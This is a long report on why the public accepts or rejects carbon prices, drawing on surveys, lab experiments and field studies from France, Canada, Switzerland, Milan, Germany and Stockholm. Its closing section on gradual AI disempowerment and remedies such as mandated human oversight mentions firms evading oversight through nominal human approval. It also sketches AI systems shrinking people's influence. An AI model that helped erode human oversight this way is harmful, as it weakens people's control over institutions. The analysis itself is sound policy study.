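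They used the same method for beliefs about the environment. A random group of respondents read that scientists agree a carbon tax would be effective in reducing pollution, which lowered the share who dismissed the plan as ineffective by about 5 points. Dividing the change in acceptance by this change in belief gave an effect of 48 points in the 2020 paper and about 40 in the later summary. Both are far less certain than the estimate for money, because dividing by such a small number magnifies any error in it. The standard error of the 48-point estimate is 23 points, so the true effect could be anywhere between 3 and 93 points. They couldn't use the method for beliefs about fairness to the poor, because telling people that the plan favoured poorer households did not change those beliefs.

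The 2020 paper estimates that about 90 per cent would approve if everybody held correct beliefs about all three matters. This is not a realistic forecast, because it rests partly on correlations and assumes that the most stubborn opponents would respond like people who were easy to convince. The abstract of the published version, *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), says only that changing beliefs can substantially increase support.

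### Why the information persuaded so few

Douenne and Fabre told about two-thirds of respondents whether a household like theirs would gain or lose, and added that the answer would be right in five cases out of six. Of those who had expected to lose and were told they would probably gain, 12 per cent came to expect a gain, 18 per cent came to expect no effect, and 70 per cent still expected to lose. Bad news was much more convincing. Of those who had expected to gain and were told they would probably lose, 81 per cent changed their minds. This group had only about 33 people, but even the bottom of the margin of error, 65 per cent, is far above 12 per cent.

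The 2020 paper attributes the difference to motivated reasoning. People who already approved of the tax were 16 points more likely to accept a correction than those who disapproved, and members of the yellow vests were 17 points less likely than opponents of the movement. Education was associated with better use of the information among supporters of the tax but not among its opponents, perhaps because educated opponents were better at finding reasons to dismiss it.

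Some of the people who still expected to lose may have reasoned correctly, though. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of losing, and who treats the message as a test that is right five times out of six, should still be 64 per cent sure of losing after reading it. Douenne and Fabre showed that the doubters did not know better, since people with the largest predicted gains, for whom the prediction was nearly always right, were just as hard to convince. But those people had also read "five cases out of six", so they could not know that the prediction was more reliable for them.

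Distrust could produce the same pattern. The survey described the policy as a plan the government was studying, partly to capture how people feel about the government. Anyone who thinks officials are trying to win support for a tax has good reason to doubt a promise of gains and to believe an admission of losses. The published version is more cautious than the 2020 paper: its abstract calls the results consistent with distrust, uncertainty or motivated reasoning, and its title replaces "biased" with "pessimistic".

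The timing of the survey probably lowered approval too. People who had recently watched a government raise fuel taxes and return almost none of the money had little reason to expect better from the next plan. But the protests can't explain the whole gap between this survey and others conducted before and after them, in which about half of French people accepted a tax increase. Those surveys specified no price, while Douenne and Fabre's respondents had just read what would happen to the price of petrol. Disbelief in dividends also isn't limited to France in 2019. Two years later, most Swiss opponents of the CO2 Act rejected the argument that careful households would gain from its rebates.

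### Telling people what they already receive

The French respondents were judging a hypothetical dividend. Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022), in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support*, studied Canada and Switzerland, where people were already receiving rebates. In Canada they surveyed the same people up to five times between February 2019, before the federal fuel charge began, and May 2020. They started with 3,313 people in five provinces, and 899 completed every round. Only Ontario and Saskatchewan had the federal charge and its rebate from the time the charge began until the last survey.

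The rebate made little difference to support for carbon pricing. In Ontario, support ended within two points of where it started, and in Saskatchewan it rose five points to 32 per cent. Party differences were far larger. In the final round, 75 per cent of Liberal supporters and 32 per cent of Conservatives in Ontario backed carbon pricing, as did 81 per cent of Liberal supporters and 13 per cent of Conservatives in Saskatchewan.

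In July 2019, soon after the rebates went out with tax returns, 55 per cent of people in Ontario and 75 per cent in Saskatchewan knew they had received one. The average estimate was 149 dollars in Ontario, where the true figure was 217, and 268 dollars in Saskatchewan, where it was 444. Much of this was guesswork, since people in provinces without the rebate also thought they had received 54 to 83 dollars on average. *General public misunderstands carbon-tax rebates in Canada* (2022), an interview with Lachapelle, gives smaller errors of 9 per cent for Ontario and 29 per cent for Saskatchewan, but these apply only to people who knew about the rebate.

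Late in 2019, after an election in which the carbon price was a major issue, the researchers showed half of 605 respondents in the two provinces a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct rebate on it. This group raised their estimates of the rebate they received. They did not become more supportive of the carbon price, and they became more likely to think that they paid more in tax than they got back. Conservative supporters accounted for most of that increase.

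The mock-up showed the rebate but not the tax, so respondents had to estimate the cost themselves. This may explain why people who learned that their rebate was larger than they had thought felt worse off. A few hundred dollars a year may look small next to a tax that people have heard a party attack for months. Showing the cost might not have helped much, because the French experiment included both the tax and the rebate, and most people didn't believe the result. The Canadian sample was too small to rule out a modest rise in support.

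Swiss residents knew even less about their rebate, although they had been receiving it for a decade. In a December 2019 survey of 1,050 people, only 12 per cent knew that most of the carbon levy's revenue went back to the public, and 85 per cent did not know that the rebate lowered their health insurance bill. The researchers asked half the respondents to leave the computer and look up the amount on their insurance form. They then showed everyone in that group a sample form with the rebate, 5.35 francs a month, highlighted.

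Information about the rebate modestly raised support for the existing levy, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but had no clear effect on support for raising the levy, even by 3 centimes a litre of heating oil. Similarly, living with a carbon price in Washington State made people more favourable to the state's carbon-pricing law without changing their view of carbon pricing in general. Information about a rebate may therefore help a government keep a carbon price but not raise it.

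Both countries deducted the rebate from another bill, so neither case tested a payment that people would almost certainly notice. Lachapelle said in 2022 that Canada planned to pay households directly and that the researchers would study the effect. But the deposits that followed were also easy to overlook.

### Where explanation or a different use of the money helped

The explanatory videos that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues showed in 20 countries did raise support, perhaps because viewers heard the reasons before they gave their opinion. Douenne and Fabre's respondents had already said that they would lose and that they opposed the plan when they read a single sentence contradicting them. Many people would rather stand by an answer than take it back a few minutes later. In Canada, respondents had just been through an election campaign and had heard the opposing case many times before they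 saw the mock-up. People who have never argued about a policy are much less resistant to a video, but supporters of a real tax rarely get to make their case first and without a reply.

The use of the revenue can also change opinions. The same French respondents who rejected the dividend strongly supported public investment and preferred standards and subsidies to taxes. They said a major obstacle to changing their habits was the lack of alternatives such as public transport, which a dividend does not provide. The use of the revenue also affects fairness. According to Linden and colleagues, cuts in taxes on work range from neutral to mildly regressive, and cuts in taxes on companies or capital are more likely to favour the rich.

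People object to a high carbon tax rate even when they like how the revenue is used. Carattini and colleagues report that support fell as the personal cost rose in choice experiments in Norway, Sweden and Turkey, and that people dislike higher rates even when the government returns the revenue. In Switzerland, people who worried little about climate change reacted most strongly to the rate.

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) measures how messages written for each reader affect support for a package of climate policies. The package includes high taxes on coal and oil, large subsidies for renewable and nuclear power, higher income tax and cuts to military spending. A reader could come to like the package more without liking the fuel taxes any better, so the separate ratings of its parts are more useful for judging carbon prices. A climate message is also a different treatment from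 a monthly rebate.

### Voting in a market with real money

Survey respondents lose nothing by rejecting a dividend, but participants in laboratory markets trade for real money and then vote on a tax that changes what they take home. Those who vote against a tax that would raise their earnings stand to lose money. Economists use "tax aversion" to mean opposition to a tax beyond what its effect on a person's own finances would explain.

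The best-known study of this kind is *Do you not like Pigou, or do you not understand him?* (2011), by Kallbekken, Kroll and Cherry. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing activities that harm other people. In the study's experimental market, some buyers' purchases reduced other participants' earnings. An example with invented numbers shows how a tax on such purchases can benefit everyone. Five buyers may each buy two units. After paying the price, a buyer gains 12 euros from the first unit and 4 from the second. Each unit bought costs each of the other four buyers 2 euros.

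| | No tax | Tax of €8 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Units each person buys | 2 | 1 |
| Gain from own purchases | €16 | €12 |
| Harm from others' purchases | −€16 | −€8 |
| Tax paid | €0 | −€8 |
| Equal share of the revenue | €0 | €8 |
| Final earnings | €0 | €4 |

Everyone ends up 4 euros better off with the tax. A voter who forgot about the returned revenue, or did not expect to receive it, would predict a loss of 4 euros and vote no. A no vote can therefore come from a mistake in the calculation as well as from dislike of taxes, which is why the title asks whether people dislike Pigou or fail to understand him.

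Kallbekken, Kroll and Cherry found votes consistent with tax aversion, though support seemed to rise when the revenue went to a narrower group of participants. In *Pigouvian tax aversion and inequity aversion in the lab* (2010), they found that self-interest did not fully explain the opposition and that people were less willing to accept a tax when it shared out the revenue more unequally. Fairness therefore matters even when participants have no political party to follow and no petrol prices to object to.

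In *The Impact of Trial Runs on the Acceptability of Pigouvian Taxes* (2011), many participants opposed two forms of tax that would have benefited them, but acceptance rose significantly after they tried the taxes. Stockholm's congestion charge also became more popular after people experienced it. However, laboratory participants see their earnings rise within minutes, whereas a household may never notice its dividend.

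Some of the opposition extends beyond taxes. *The Acceptability of Efficiency-enhancing Environmental Taxes, Subsidies and Regulation* found that participants often opposed subsidies and rules that would have made the group better off. Kroll's (2017) summary of this research links the opposition to people's wider views of society. How far people accept hierarchy matters more for their views on taxes and subsidies, and how individualistic they are matters more for their views on quantity limits.

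In *The Role of Budgetary Information in the Preference for Externality-Correcting Subsidies*, Heres, Kallbekken and Galarraga (2015) found much more support for a subsidy than for a tax that should in theory have had the same results. Participants expected to earn more from the subsidy but did not expect it to change behaviour more. Their preference for the subsidy grew when they were less certain how the government would spend the tax revenue or pay for the subsidy, which is consistent with loss aversion.

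Voters can also misjudge who pays a tax. In *Are We Taxing Ourselves?*, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010) let consumers in experimental markets choose between taxes on themselves and taxes on sellers. Taxes on sellers were more popular when consumers underestimated how much of the cost they would bear through higher prices. Americans' preference for taxing companies' emissions over paying a one-dollar household fee may partly reflect the same mistake.

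These experiments show that opposition survives when the facts are simple and a no vote costs money. But the sums are small, and a participant who can give up a few euros to express a dislike of taxes might think harder before giving up a dividend of several hundred. In a national referendum, though, one vote almost never changes the result, so expressing that dislike costs the voter practically nothing.

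### "Tax" or "offset"

If people dislike taxes as such, calling a tax something else might win some of them over. The New Republic's *Lab-Conditions Tax Avoidance* describes a test with two bonds of equal risk. One paid 400 dollars a year and lost 100 to tax, and the other paid 300 dollars tax-free. Seventy-seven per cent preferred the tax-free bond, although both left the investor with the same amount. Some may have worried that the tax would rise.

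The psychologist David Hardisty and colleagues applied the idea to carbon in 2010. Americans chose between two otherwise identical products, one of which cost slightly more because it included a charge to pay for cutting CO2. For example, a flight from New York to Los Angeles cost $345 without the charge and $352 with it. Half the participants read that the charge was a carbon tax, and half that it was a carbon offset. The table shows the share who chose the more expensive product.

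| | Offset, first study | Tax, first study | Offset, second study | Tax, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56% | 50% | 64% | 62% |
| Independents | 49% | 28% | 63% | 37% |
| Republicans | 53% | 13% | 58% | 26% |

In the first study, the two groups also read slightly different reasons for the charge. The second study changed only the word, and the pattern was the same. Party hardly mattered when the charge was called an "offset", but Republicans were less than half as likely to pay when it was called a "tax".

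Participants in the second study also wrote down their thoughts as they chose. Democrats tended to think first of reasons to pay, whichever name they saw, while Republicans who saw the word "tax" started with reasons for the cheaper ticket. The researchers then told people what order to list their reasons in. According to Pacific Standard's *A Tax By Any Other Name Gains Wider Support*, only 46 per cent of Republicans told to begin with reasons for the tax did so.

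The label would probably have a smaller effect on a public vote. Only about 60 Republicans took part in the first study, so its 40-point gap is very uncertain, and participants were not spending their own money. More importantly, the label had a much weaker effect on independents' and Republicans' support for making the charge compulsory. People may be willing to buy an offset because they can refuse it, whereas a carbon price applies to everyone.

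Participants also heard the word "offset" without anyone disputing it. In a real campaign, opponents can call a charge a tax whatever its official name, as Abbott did in Australia. People then have another reason to distrust the government if it seems to be hiding a tax.

### Steady or rising prices

Governments can also choose how a carbon price changes over time. Economists usually recommend a rising price because emission limits get tighter. Politicians have another reason to favor a rising price, since starting low gives people time to adapt. France, Canada, British Columbia and Ireland all adopted rising schedules.

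Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout tested this idea in 2020 with people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. They compared cost paths with the same average, much like choosing between paying 50 euros a month throughout and paying a charge that climbs from 20 euros to 80. Majorities in all four countries supported the constant path, whether the average cost was low or high, and rising paths received little support. People's preferences were related to how far ahead they think and to a wish to keep their spending steady.

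The result doesn't mean that a government should start with a high price, because respondents compared price paths with the same average. A government that can't get 50 euros through parliament may be choosing between 20 euros and nothing. Switzerland's levy on heating fuels might never have existed if it had started at the rate it later reached.

Carbon prices that rise on a schedule have a political drawback that a survey can't capture. Each increase gives opponents a date to campaign around, as Canada's did every April, and the schedule lets them attack prices that nobody has paid yet.

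## Field studies of visible prices and of people who had to pay

Most people in those experiments never paid the tax they were judging, and the rest could lose only a few euros. Field studies follow shoppers, drivers and householders who faced a real charge or a rule that would cost them money. Some measure what people buy when they notice a tax, and others measure how people vote when a policy makes them worse off.

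### Taxes on the shelf and at the till

In most American shops the price on the shelf leaves out sales tax, which the cashier adds at the till. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested whether shoppers take this tax into account when choosing a product. For three weeks in early 2006 they added labels showing the price with the 7.375 per cent tax included to about 750 cosmetics, deodorants and hair accessories in a Californian supermarket. The products cost no more than before, but their sales fell by about 8 per cent compared with other toiletries in the same aisle and with toiletries in two similar shops nearby.

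Judging by how demand in these shops usually responded to prices, a real price rise of 7.375 per cent would have cut sales by about 11.7 per cent. The two figures show how much weight shoppers had been giving the tax:

weight on the tax = 1 − (fall in sales from the labels ÷ fall expected from an equal price rise) = 1 − (7.6 ÷ 11.7) = 0.35

Shoppers had been reacting to the tax about a third as strongly as to an equal rise in the posted price. They knew about the tax but did not think of it at the shelf. In a survey, the typical shopper knew for seven out of eight products whether the tax applied.

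Hundreds of new labels might have put shoppers off for other reasons, so Chetty and colleagues also studied American beer taxes between 1970 and 2003. When a state raised its beer tax, which is included in the posted price, each 1 per cent added to the price cut consumption by about 0.9 per cent. An equal rise in the sales tax, which is added only at the till, cut it by 0.2 per cent at most. Sales tax also makes other goods more expensive, but correcting for that raises the figure only to about 0.3 per cent. The gap remained after three years, so people did not simply need time to learn. In *Attention Variation and Welfare*, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones later found the same weak response to less visible taxes among 2,998 online shoppers.

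Petrol stations would include a carbon price in the posted price, as happens with the beer tax, so drivers should respond to it as they would to any other price rise. But these studies cover only whether people notice a cost, not whether they trace it to a policy. Beer drinkers could buy less without knowing that their state legislature had raised the price. Under emissions trading, permit costs that end up in the pump price should save about as much fuel as a carbon tax of the same size, while giving drivers less reason to blame a minister. If drivers didn't notice the cost, it would provoke less anger but also save less fuel.

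### Tolls that drivers stopped noticing

The political effect of visibility is harder to measure, because governments rarely make an existing charge less noticeable without changing anything else. American toll roads came close to doing this when they introduced electronic devices that pay the toll as a car drives through. For *E-ZTAX*, Finkelstein (2009) collected toll records for 123 roads, bridges and tunnels, going back 50 years on average. By 2005, 87 of them had adopted electronic payment, at different times.

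Drivers who paid tolls electronically were much less likely to know how much they had paid. In a survey of people who had just used the Massachusetts Turnpike, 85 per cent of electronic payers misjudged the toll, compared with 31 per cent of those who paid cash. Regular commuters into New York showed a similar gap.

After adopting electronic payment, toll authorities raised tolls by about 1.5 percentage points a year more than they otherwise would have. By the time 60 per cent of payments were electronic, tolls were 20 to 40 per cent higher than they would have been with cash alone. Finkelstein found two changes that help explain this. Once drivers paid electronically, traffic, which had never responded much to tolls, responded even less, and authorities became less likely to avoid toll increases in state election years.

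This is the most direct support so far for the traceable-cost explanation, because the road and the authority stayed the same while drivers' awareness of the tolls fell. An authority could have adopted electronic payment because it was already planning to raise tolls, but tolls had been roughly flat before adoption and rose most where electronic payment spread fastest.

Electronic payers in Massachusetts who got the toll wrong overestimated it by $1.33 on average, when the average toll was about $1.15. This complicates the idea that officials took advantage of drivers who thought the road was cheap. Drivers may object less to a charge they rarely think about, even if they would guess too high when asked.

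Fuel taxes are harder to hide. A driver who pays by card still sees the price on the pump, and opponents of a carbon price can draw attention to the cost, as politicians in New South Wales and Ontario did. No party campaigned nationally against the tolls in Finkelstein's data.

### Milan's ban on older diesel cars

Toll increases show what officials think voters will tolerate. To find out whether voters punish officials for imposing a cost, researchers have to follow the people who bear it and compare them with similar people who don't. *The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues, 2024) does this for Milan. In July 2018 the city's centre-left mayor, Giuseppe Sala, announced a weekday ban on the most polluting vehicles across 72 per cent of the city to reduce air pollution. The median owner estimated a loss of 3,750 euros, about 17 per cent of a typical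 resident's yearly income. The Lega, a right-wing populist party, led the opposition to the ban and said it punished the poor.

The ban applied to diesel cars in an emission class called Euro 4, but not to Euro 4 petrol cars or to the newer Euro 5 diesels. Colantone and colleagues surveyed car owners and compared the share in each group who had voted for the Lega in the European election of May 2019:

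effect of the ban = (Euro 4 diesel − Euro 4 petrol) − (Euro 5 diesel − Euro 5 petrol)

The second bracket removes any general difference between people who drive diesel and petrol cars. That leaves a shift of 13.5 points towards the Lega, in a sample where 24 per cent voted for it. This figure is the average of six versions of the calculation, which range from 9 to 18 points and are all imprecise. The version that Colantone and colleagues treat as their benchmark gives 18.3 points, but the true effect could be anywhere from 3 to 34 points.

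The groups also differed in income. Thirty-nine per cent of the Euro 4 diesel owners had incomes above 70,000 euros, compared with 6 to 20 per cent of the owners in the other groups. The calculation adjusts for income, and richer people were less likely to vote for the Lega, so this difference probably doesn't explain the result. Respondents were also recalling a vote from 20 months earlier. But two checks support the finding. Affected owners had not been moving towards the Lega before the announcement, and owners of diesels the ban didn't cover did not move towards it afterwards.

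Owners of these cars could still drive them when they voted, because the ban did not reach Euro 4 diesels until October 2019. The prospect of the cost was enough to change their votes. The same seems to have happened in Australia, where support for costly climate action was lowest just before the carbon price began.

About half of the new Lega voters had previously voted for very small parties, and only 3 per cent for the mayor's Democratic Party. The Democratic Party suffered no measurable loss among affected car owners, so a politician who watched only its share of the vote would have missed the backlash. The study doesn't show whether the mayor lost votes overall because of the ban, since people with cleaner cars may have liked it.

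The affected owners were as likely as others to support making Italy climate-neutral by 2050, and more likely to express interest in paying to plant trees. But they were 36 points more likely to agree that protecting the environment was more a job for governments and big firms than for citizens. Like many of the yellow vests, they seem to have objected to who was paying.

Affected owners who received compensation from the city were no more likely to vote for the Lega than owners whose cars escaped the ban. The timing weakens this as evidence that compensation works. Applications opened only seven weeks before the election, and only for households with incomes below 25,000 euros, or 28,000 for older people. Everyone else had to wait until 2020. Only about 12 per cent of the affected owners in the survey reported incomes below 30,000 euros, so most of those who received compensation probably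 got it after they had voted, and it could have influenced their votes only if they expected it. People who trusted the city may also have been more likely to apply, and Colantone and colleagues don't claim that the payments caused the difference.

### Dutch energy bills and Ontario's wind turbines

The Milan ban imposed one large loss on each owner. A carbon price is more like a rise in energy bills, which Erik Voeten studied in *The Energy Transition and Support for the Radical Right* (2025). The Netherlands had raised taxes on household energy and used the revenue to subsidise renewable power. People who paid the higher bills without benefiting from the subsidies became more likely to vote for the radical right. PoliSciData, a website that summarises political science research, reports no detectable change in these people's views on immigration and the European Union, or in where they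 placed themselves between left and right. The main comparison concerned renters, but homeowners who struggled with energy costs also moved towards the radical right.

Renters can rarely put solar panels on the roof, so they were paying for a subsidy that mostly went to other people. The Dutch result may therefore reflect the use of the revenue as much as the tax, and a dividend paid to everyone might have had a different effect.

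A policy can also provoke voters without costing them money. Stokes (2015), in *Governments who push popular climate policies can be punished*, examined Ontario, where the provincial government had made it easier to build wind turbines. The governing party lost between 4 and 10 per cent of its vote share in the areas that received them. Colantone and colleagues add that the effect extended about three kilometres from a turbine, and that the party lost votes over proposed turbines as well as working ones. *Policy Feedback in Renewable Energy Implementation* explains that the province makes a good natural experiment because developers chose sites mainly for their wind, which is unrelated to electoral boundaries.

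Most people in Ontario never lived near a turbine, but those who did were concentrated in a few places, where they could organise and influence a local result, as Olson's theory predicts for small groups with a lot at stake. Stokes suggests sharing revenue with host communities. But turbines don't always hurt the party that favours them. Across whole electoral districts in the United States, each additional 100 megawatts of wind power raised the Democratic vote by about 1.7 points. These districts include landowners who collect rent and workers who build the turbines, as well as neighbours who dislike the noise.

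### Germany's heating law

In 2023 Germany amended its building energy law to require new heating systems to run on at least 65 per cent renewable energy, which for many homes meant a heat pump. Economists often contrast visible taxes with rules whose costs people overlook, but people could easily imagine the cost of this rule. Gas and oil still supplied more than 70 per cent of the country's heat, according to Clean Energy Wire. The press obtained a draft before the government had finished it or explained how it would help people pay. The newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung called what followed one of the greatest political dramas in recent German history.

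The law also affected votes. *The Electoral Impact of Housing Climate Policy* compares the October 2023 state elections in Bavaria and Hesse with the election in Lower Saxony a year earlier. This helps separate the effect of the heating law from that of the energy price shock, which affected all three states. In the municipalities where the law would cost people most, the conservatives gained 6.5 points and the far right 2.4, while the parties in the federal government lost 2.9. The combined gains are about three times the governing parties' losses, which suggests that much of the increase came from smaller parties, as in Milan. Because the results are for municipalities, they can't show whether the people who switched parties were the owners of old boilers.

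Parliament had passed the law only a month before those elections, and it did not take effect until January 2024, so voters were again reacting to a cost they expected. Many were probably wrong about its size. In a survey of 2,377 people, respondents' estimates of what the law would cost them had little to do with how they heated their homes but varied with the party they supported. Even major changes to the law's design did not win majority support. In France, too, people who were told that they would gain from a carbon dividend went on expecting to lose.

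Germans were already paying a carbon price on heating fuel at the time. At 30 euros a tonne, it added about 160 euros a year, before value-added tax, to the heating bill of a house that burned 2,000 litres of oil. A heat pump can cost tens of thousands of euros before subsidies. In this case the rule caused far more uproar than the carbon price, which suggests that the legal form of a policy matters less than whether people can picture a large bill and know which minister to blame for it.

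The conservatives promised to abolish the law, and n-tv reported in July that they had succeeded (*Bundestag beschließt das neue Heizungsgesetz*, 2026). Both chambers of parliament approved a replacement against the advice of many experts, according to *Parlament beschließt neues Heizungsgesetz GModG* (2026).

### Large losses for a few and small costs for everyone

The evidence from Milan, the Netherlands, Ontario and Germany is stronger than a correlation in an opinion poll. In each place, a policy imposed a cost on some people for reasons largely unrelated to their politics, and they or their areas then voted differently from similar people or areas that the policy spared. The cost therefore probably changed votes among those who bore it.

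A national carbon price is harder to study this way because it affects everyone. Researchers can compare people who drive a lot with people who drive a little, but this comparison misses any change of opinion that both groups share. If a fuel tax lowered support for the government by five points in both groups, the comparison would show no effect.

The losses were also much bigger than those from a typical carbon price. If votes moved in proportion to cost, the Milan result would imply a shift of about 0.36 points for every 100 euros. At a carbon price of 50 euros a tonne, the owner of a typical American car would pay 230 euros a year. The implied shift is less than one point if drivers think only about the coming year, and about eight if they add up ten years of payments. In Washington State, an expected cost of 266 dollars a year lowered support by seven or eight points. But Washingtonians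 were voting on the tax itself rather than choosing a party, as the Milanese were, and plenty of people would vote against a tax and still support the party that proposed it.

A small shift among many people can also matter more than a large shift among a few. Euro 4 diesels were 5 per cent of the vehicles registered in Milan. If all car owners turned out at the same rate, a swing of 13.5 points among 5 per cent of them would change the total by only 0.7 points. A carbon price that moved every driver by one point would change the result more, even though no individual would seem particularly angry.

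### Stockholm: opposition before, support after

Stockholm's congestion charge cost a large number of people a small amount each. Drivers paid the equivalent of 1 to 2 euros each time they crossed the edge of the inner city on a weekday, up to 6 euros a day, according to *The Stockholm congestion charges – five years on*. The city tried the charge from January to July 2006 and held a referendum on it in September.

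Few residents had asked for Stockholm's congestion charge. The Green Party made it a condition of supporting a Social Democratic national government, even though the city's Social Democratic mayor had promised not to introduce one. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, reports that attitudes became more negative between the decision to introduce the charge and its start, when about two-thirds of people opposed it. Opinion became more favourable during the trial, and 54 per cent supported the experiment in the last poll, according to Access Magazine. About 52 per cent voted to keep the charge.

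That majority existed only inside the city. About half of the neighbouring municipalities also held votes, and most of the people who voted across the county opposed the charge. Suburban drivers paid to enter the city but did not live on the streets that had become quieter. The county total probably exaggerates the opposition, because opponents of the charge had pushed for the suburban votes. Parties that opposed the charge won the general election that year. They nevertheless brought it back permanently in August 2007, and support later rose above two-thirds, as Eliasson's overview *The Stockholm congestion charges* (2014) describes.

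The simplest explanation for the change is that people could see the charge working. Queues shrank as soon as the trial began. The trial ended seven weeks before the referendum, so voters could also compare the streets with and without the charge. This fits the view that opponents had doubted the charge would achieve anything and changed their minds when it did.

Familiarity may also have mattered. Eliasson and Jonsson (2011) argue in *The unexpected "yes"* that Stockholm's experience supports the idea that people accept road charges more readily once they know them. Drivers who have only read about a charge may imagine something worse than the 2 euros they find bearable after months of paying it. Loss aversion could have the same effect, because after the trial residents had quieter streets to lose.

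Other things changed during those months too. The city ran extra buses, which gave drivers the kind of alternative that French respondents said they lacked. Newspapers published more favourable articles about the charge and fewer neutral ones, while the share of critical articles hardly changed. The public became more favourable at about the same time, so it is difficult to say whether the press influenced the public or the public influenced the press.

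Party politics probably explains part of the later rise. Once the parties that had fought the charge were running it themselves, no large party had a reason to campaign for its abolition. People were used to British Columbia's carbon tax too, but it didn't survive once a large party had promised to scrap it. Experience may win people over mainly when politicians stop fighting over the policy.

Other cities' experience suggests that support for a charge depends on whether people have lived with it first. According to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging*, opposition to London's charge was strongest before it began and then largely disappeared, whereas Edinburgh held its vote first and a clear majority rejected the charge. The group campaigns for such charges, and three cities are a small sample. Any such collection of cases is also biased, because a charge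 that opponents stop before it starts cannot become popular.

Stockholm's congestion charge eased traffic within days on the same roads where drivers paid it. That probably did the most to build support, and a carbon price can't offer a similar benefit. The nearest equivalent is visible spending, such as the free bus travel for young people that Washington State already had when it voted on whether to repeal its carbon price.

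## AI disempowerment: the remedies and what the public would pay for them

A measure against AI disempowerment could not bring a benefit as quick or visible as Stockholm's shorter traffic queues, because it would preserve an influence that people already have and seldom think about. The evidence on what the public would give up for such a measure comes from opinion polls, a few experiments with real money and a set of local votes on data centres in November 2026.

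### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want. It gives two reasons. People deliberately steer these institutions by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also can't run without people's work, so their leaders have an incentive to keep people reasonably content. This dependence is easy to underrate because no society has ever been without it.

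A government funded by taxes on wages depends on its citizens being healthy, educated and willing to work. If AI companies' profits funded most of its budget instead, the government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on income from natural resources and respond less to their people's needs. AI could also do much of the work of police and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

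AI could disempower people without any system seizing power or anyone intending it. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions will have higher costs and react more slowly than a rival that lets AI decide, so it loses business until it does the same. Workers then earn less, and producers have less reason to make what those workers want. Young people have less reason to train for work that AI may soon take over. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and the media, so people's loss of economic influence spreads to politics and culture, and elections would still be held but would have less effect.

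In the milder version of the disempowerment argument, people might get richer even as their share of economic decisions shrinks, and growth figures would look excellent. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

The argument depends on AI becoming better and cheaper than people at nearly everything, and on nobody stopping it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A public that fought AI as hard as the yellow vests fought the fuel tax might interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues consider this possibility but doubt that noticing the problem would be enough, since the companies that gain from AI will also try to shape public opinion and the law.

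### The remedies and who would pay

According to Kulveit and colleagues, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They propose limiting AI's influence through measures such as laws requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on what AI systems may own or do autonomously. They also suggest taxing the revenue that AI generates, both to redistribute it and to subsidise human participation in important sectors. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that the economist Charles Jones has suggested taxing GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, to pay for safety research. Another option is to slow development, for example by pausing it until AI is proven safe, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans about. Governments could also directly restrict the replacement of workers with AI. Individuals could give up AI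 services or pay more for human work, much as some consumers boycott companies.

These measures differ in who pays first and in how easily a household could trace the cost.

| Remedy | Who pays first | What a household might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Slower development | AI companies and their investors | Very little, since people rarely miss a product that doesn't exist yet |
| Tax on computing power or AI revenue | AI companies and other buyers of chips | Dearer subscriptions or tighter limits on free services |
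| Limits on replacing workers | Employers | Prices that fall less than they would have |
| Required human decision-makers | Hospitals, courts, schools and firms | Longer waits, higher fees or higher taxes |
| Forgoing AI or paying more for human work | The person who chooses to | The full cost, every time |

Nobody has measured the effects in the last column, which are guesses based on how taxes and rules usually affect prices. People would notice a ban on a service they already use far more than a delay to the next one.

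Kulveit and colleagues warn that such limits often sacrifice something valuable, and that the more they sacrifice, the harder companies will try to get around them. For example, a firm could employ a human to approve an AI system's decisions without reading them. The limits also work poorly if only some countries adopt them, because the others would gain economic power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard most limits as stopgaps.

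The obvious way to make an AI tax popular would be to return the money as a dividend, but this raises a difficulty that carbon pricing doesn't have. People who lived on the payments would depend on the state, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. A dividend could therefore further reduce people's political influence even as it eased their loss of income. A small payment to people who still earn wages would carry much less risk than one that replaced their wages.

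### Polls with and without a price

Americans favour limits on AI by wide margins when pollsters don't mention a cost. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 76 per cent of adults said companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. The Future of Life Institute found that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds an immediate pause. Demand Progress and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for stricter rules, but pollsters with no such aim get similar results.

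Specific remedies also have majority support in surveys. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports a Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 adults in which more than 73 per cent wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of workers earning less than 50,000 dollars a year said they would stop the development of AI that could eliminate a lot of jobs. But people who want a right to see a human doctor may not accept the longer waits or higher fees that might come with it.

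Some polls do present a trade-off, but only a general one between caution and speed. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank. Eighty per cent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred speed. Support for the rules was 88 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among Republicans. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll from that December in which 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development and 2 in 10 wanted to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

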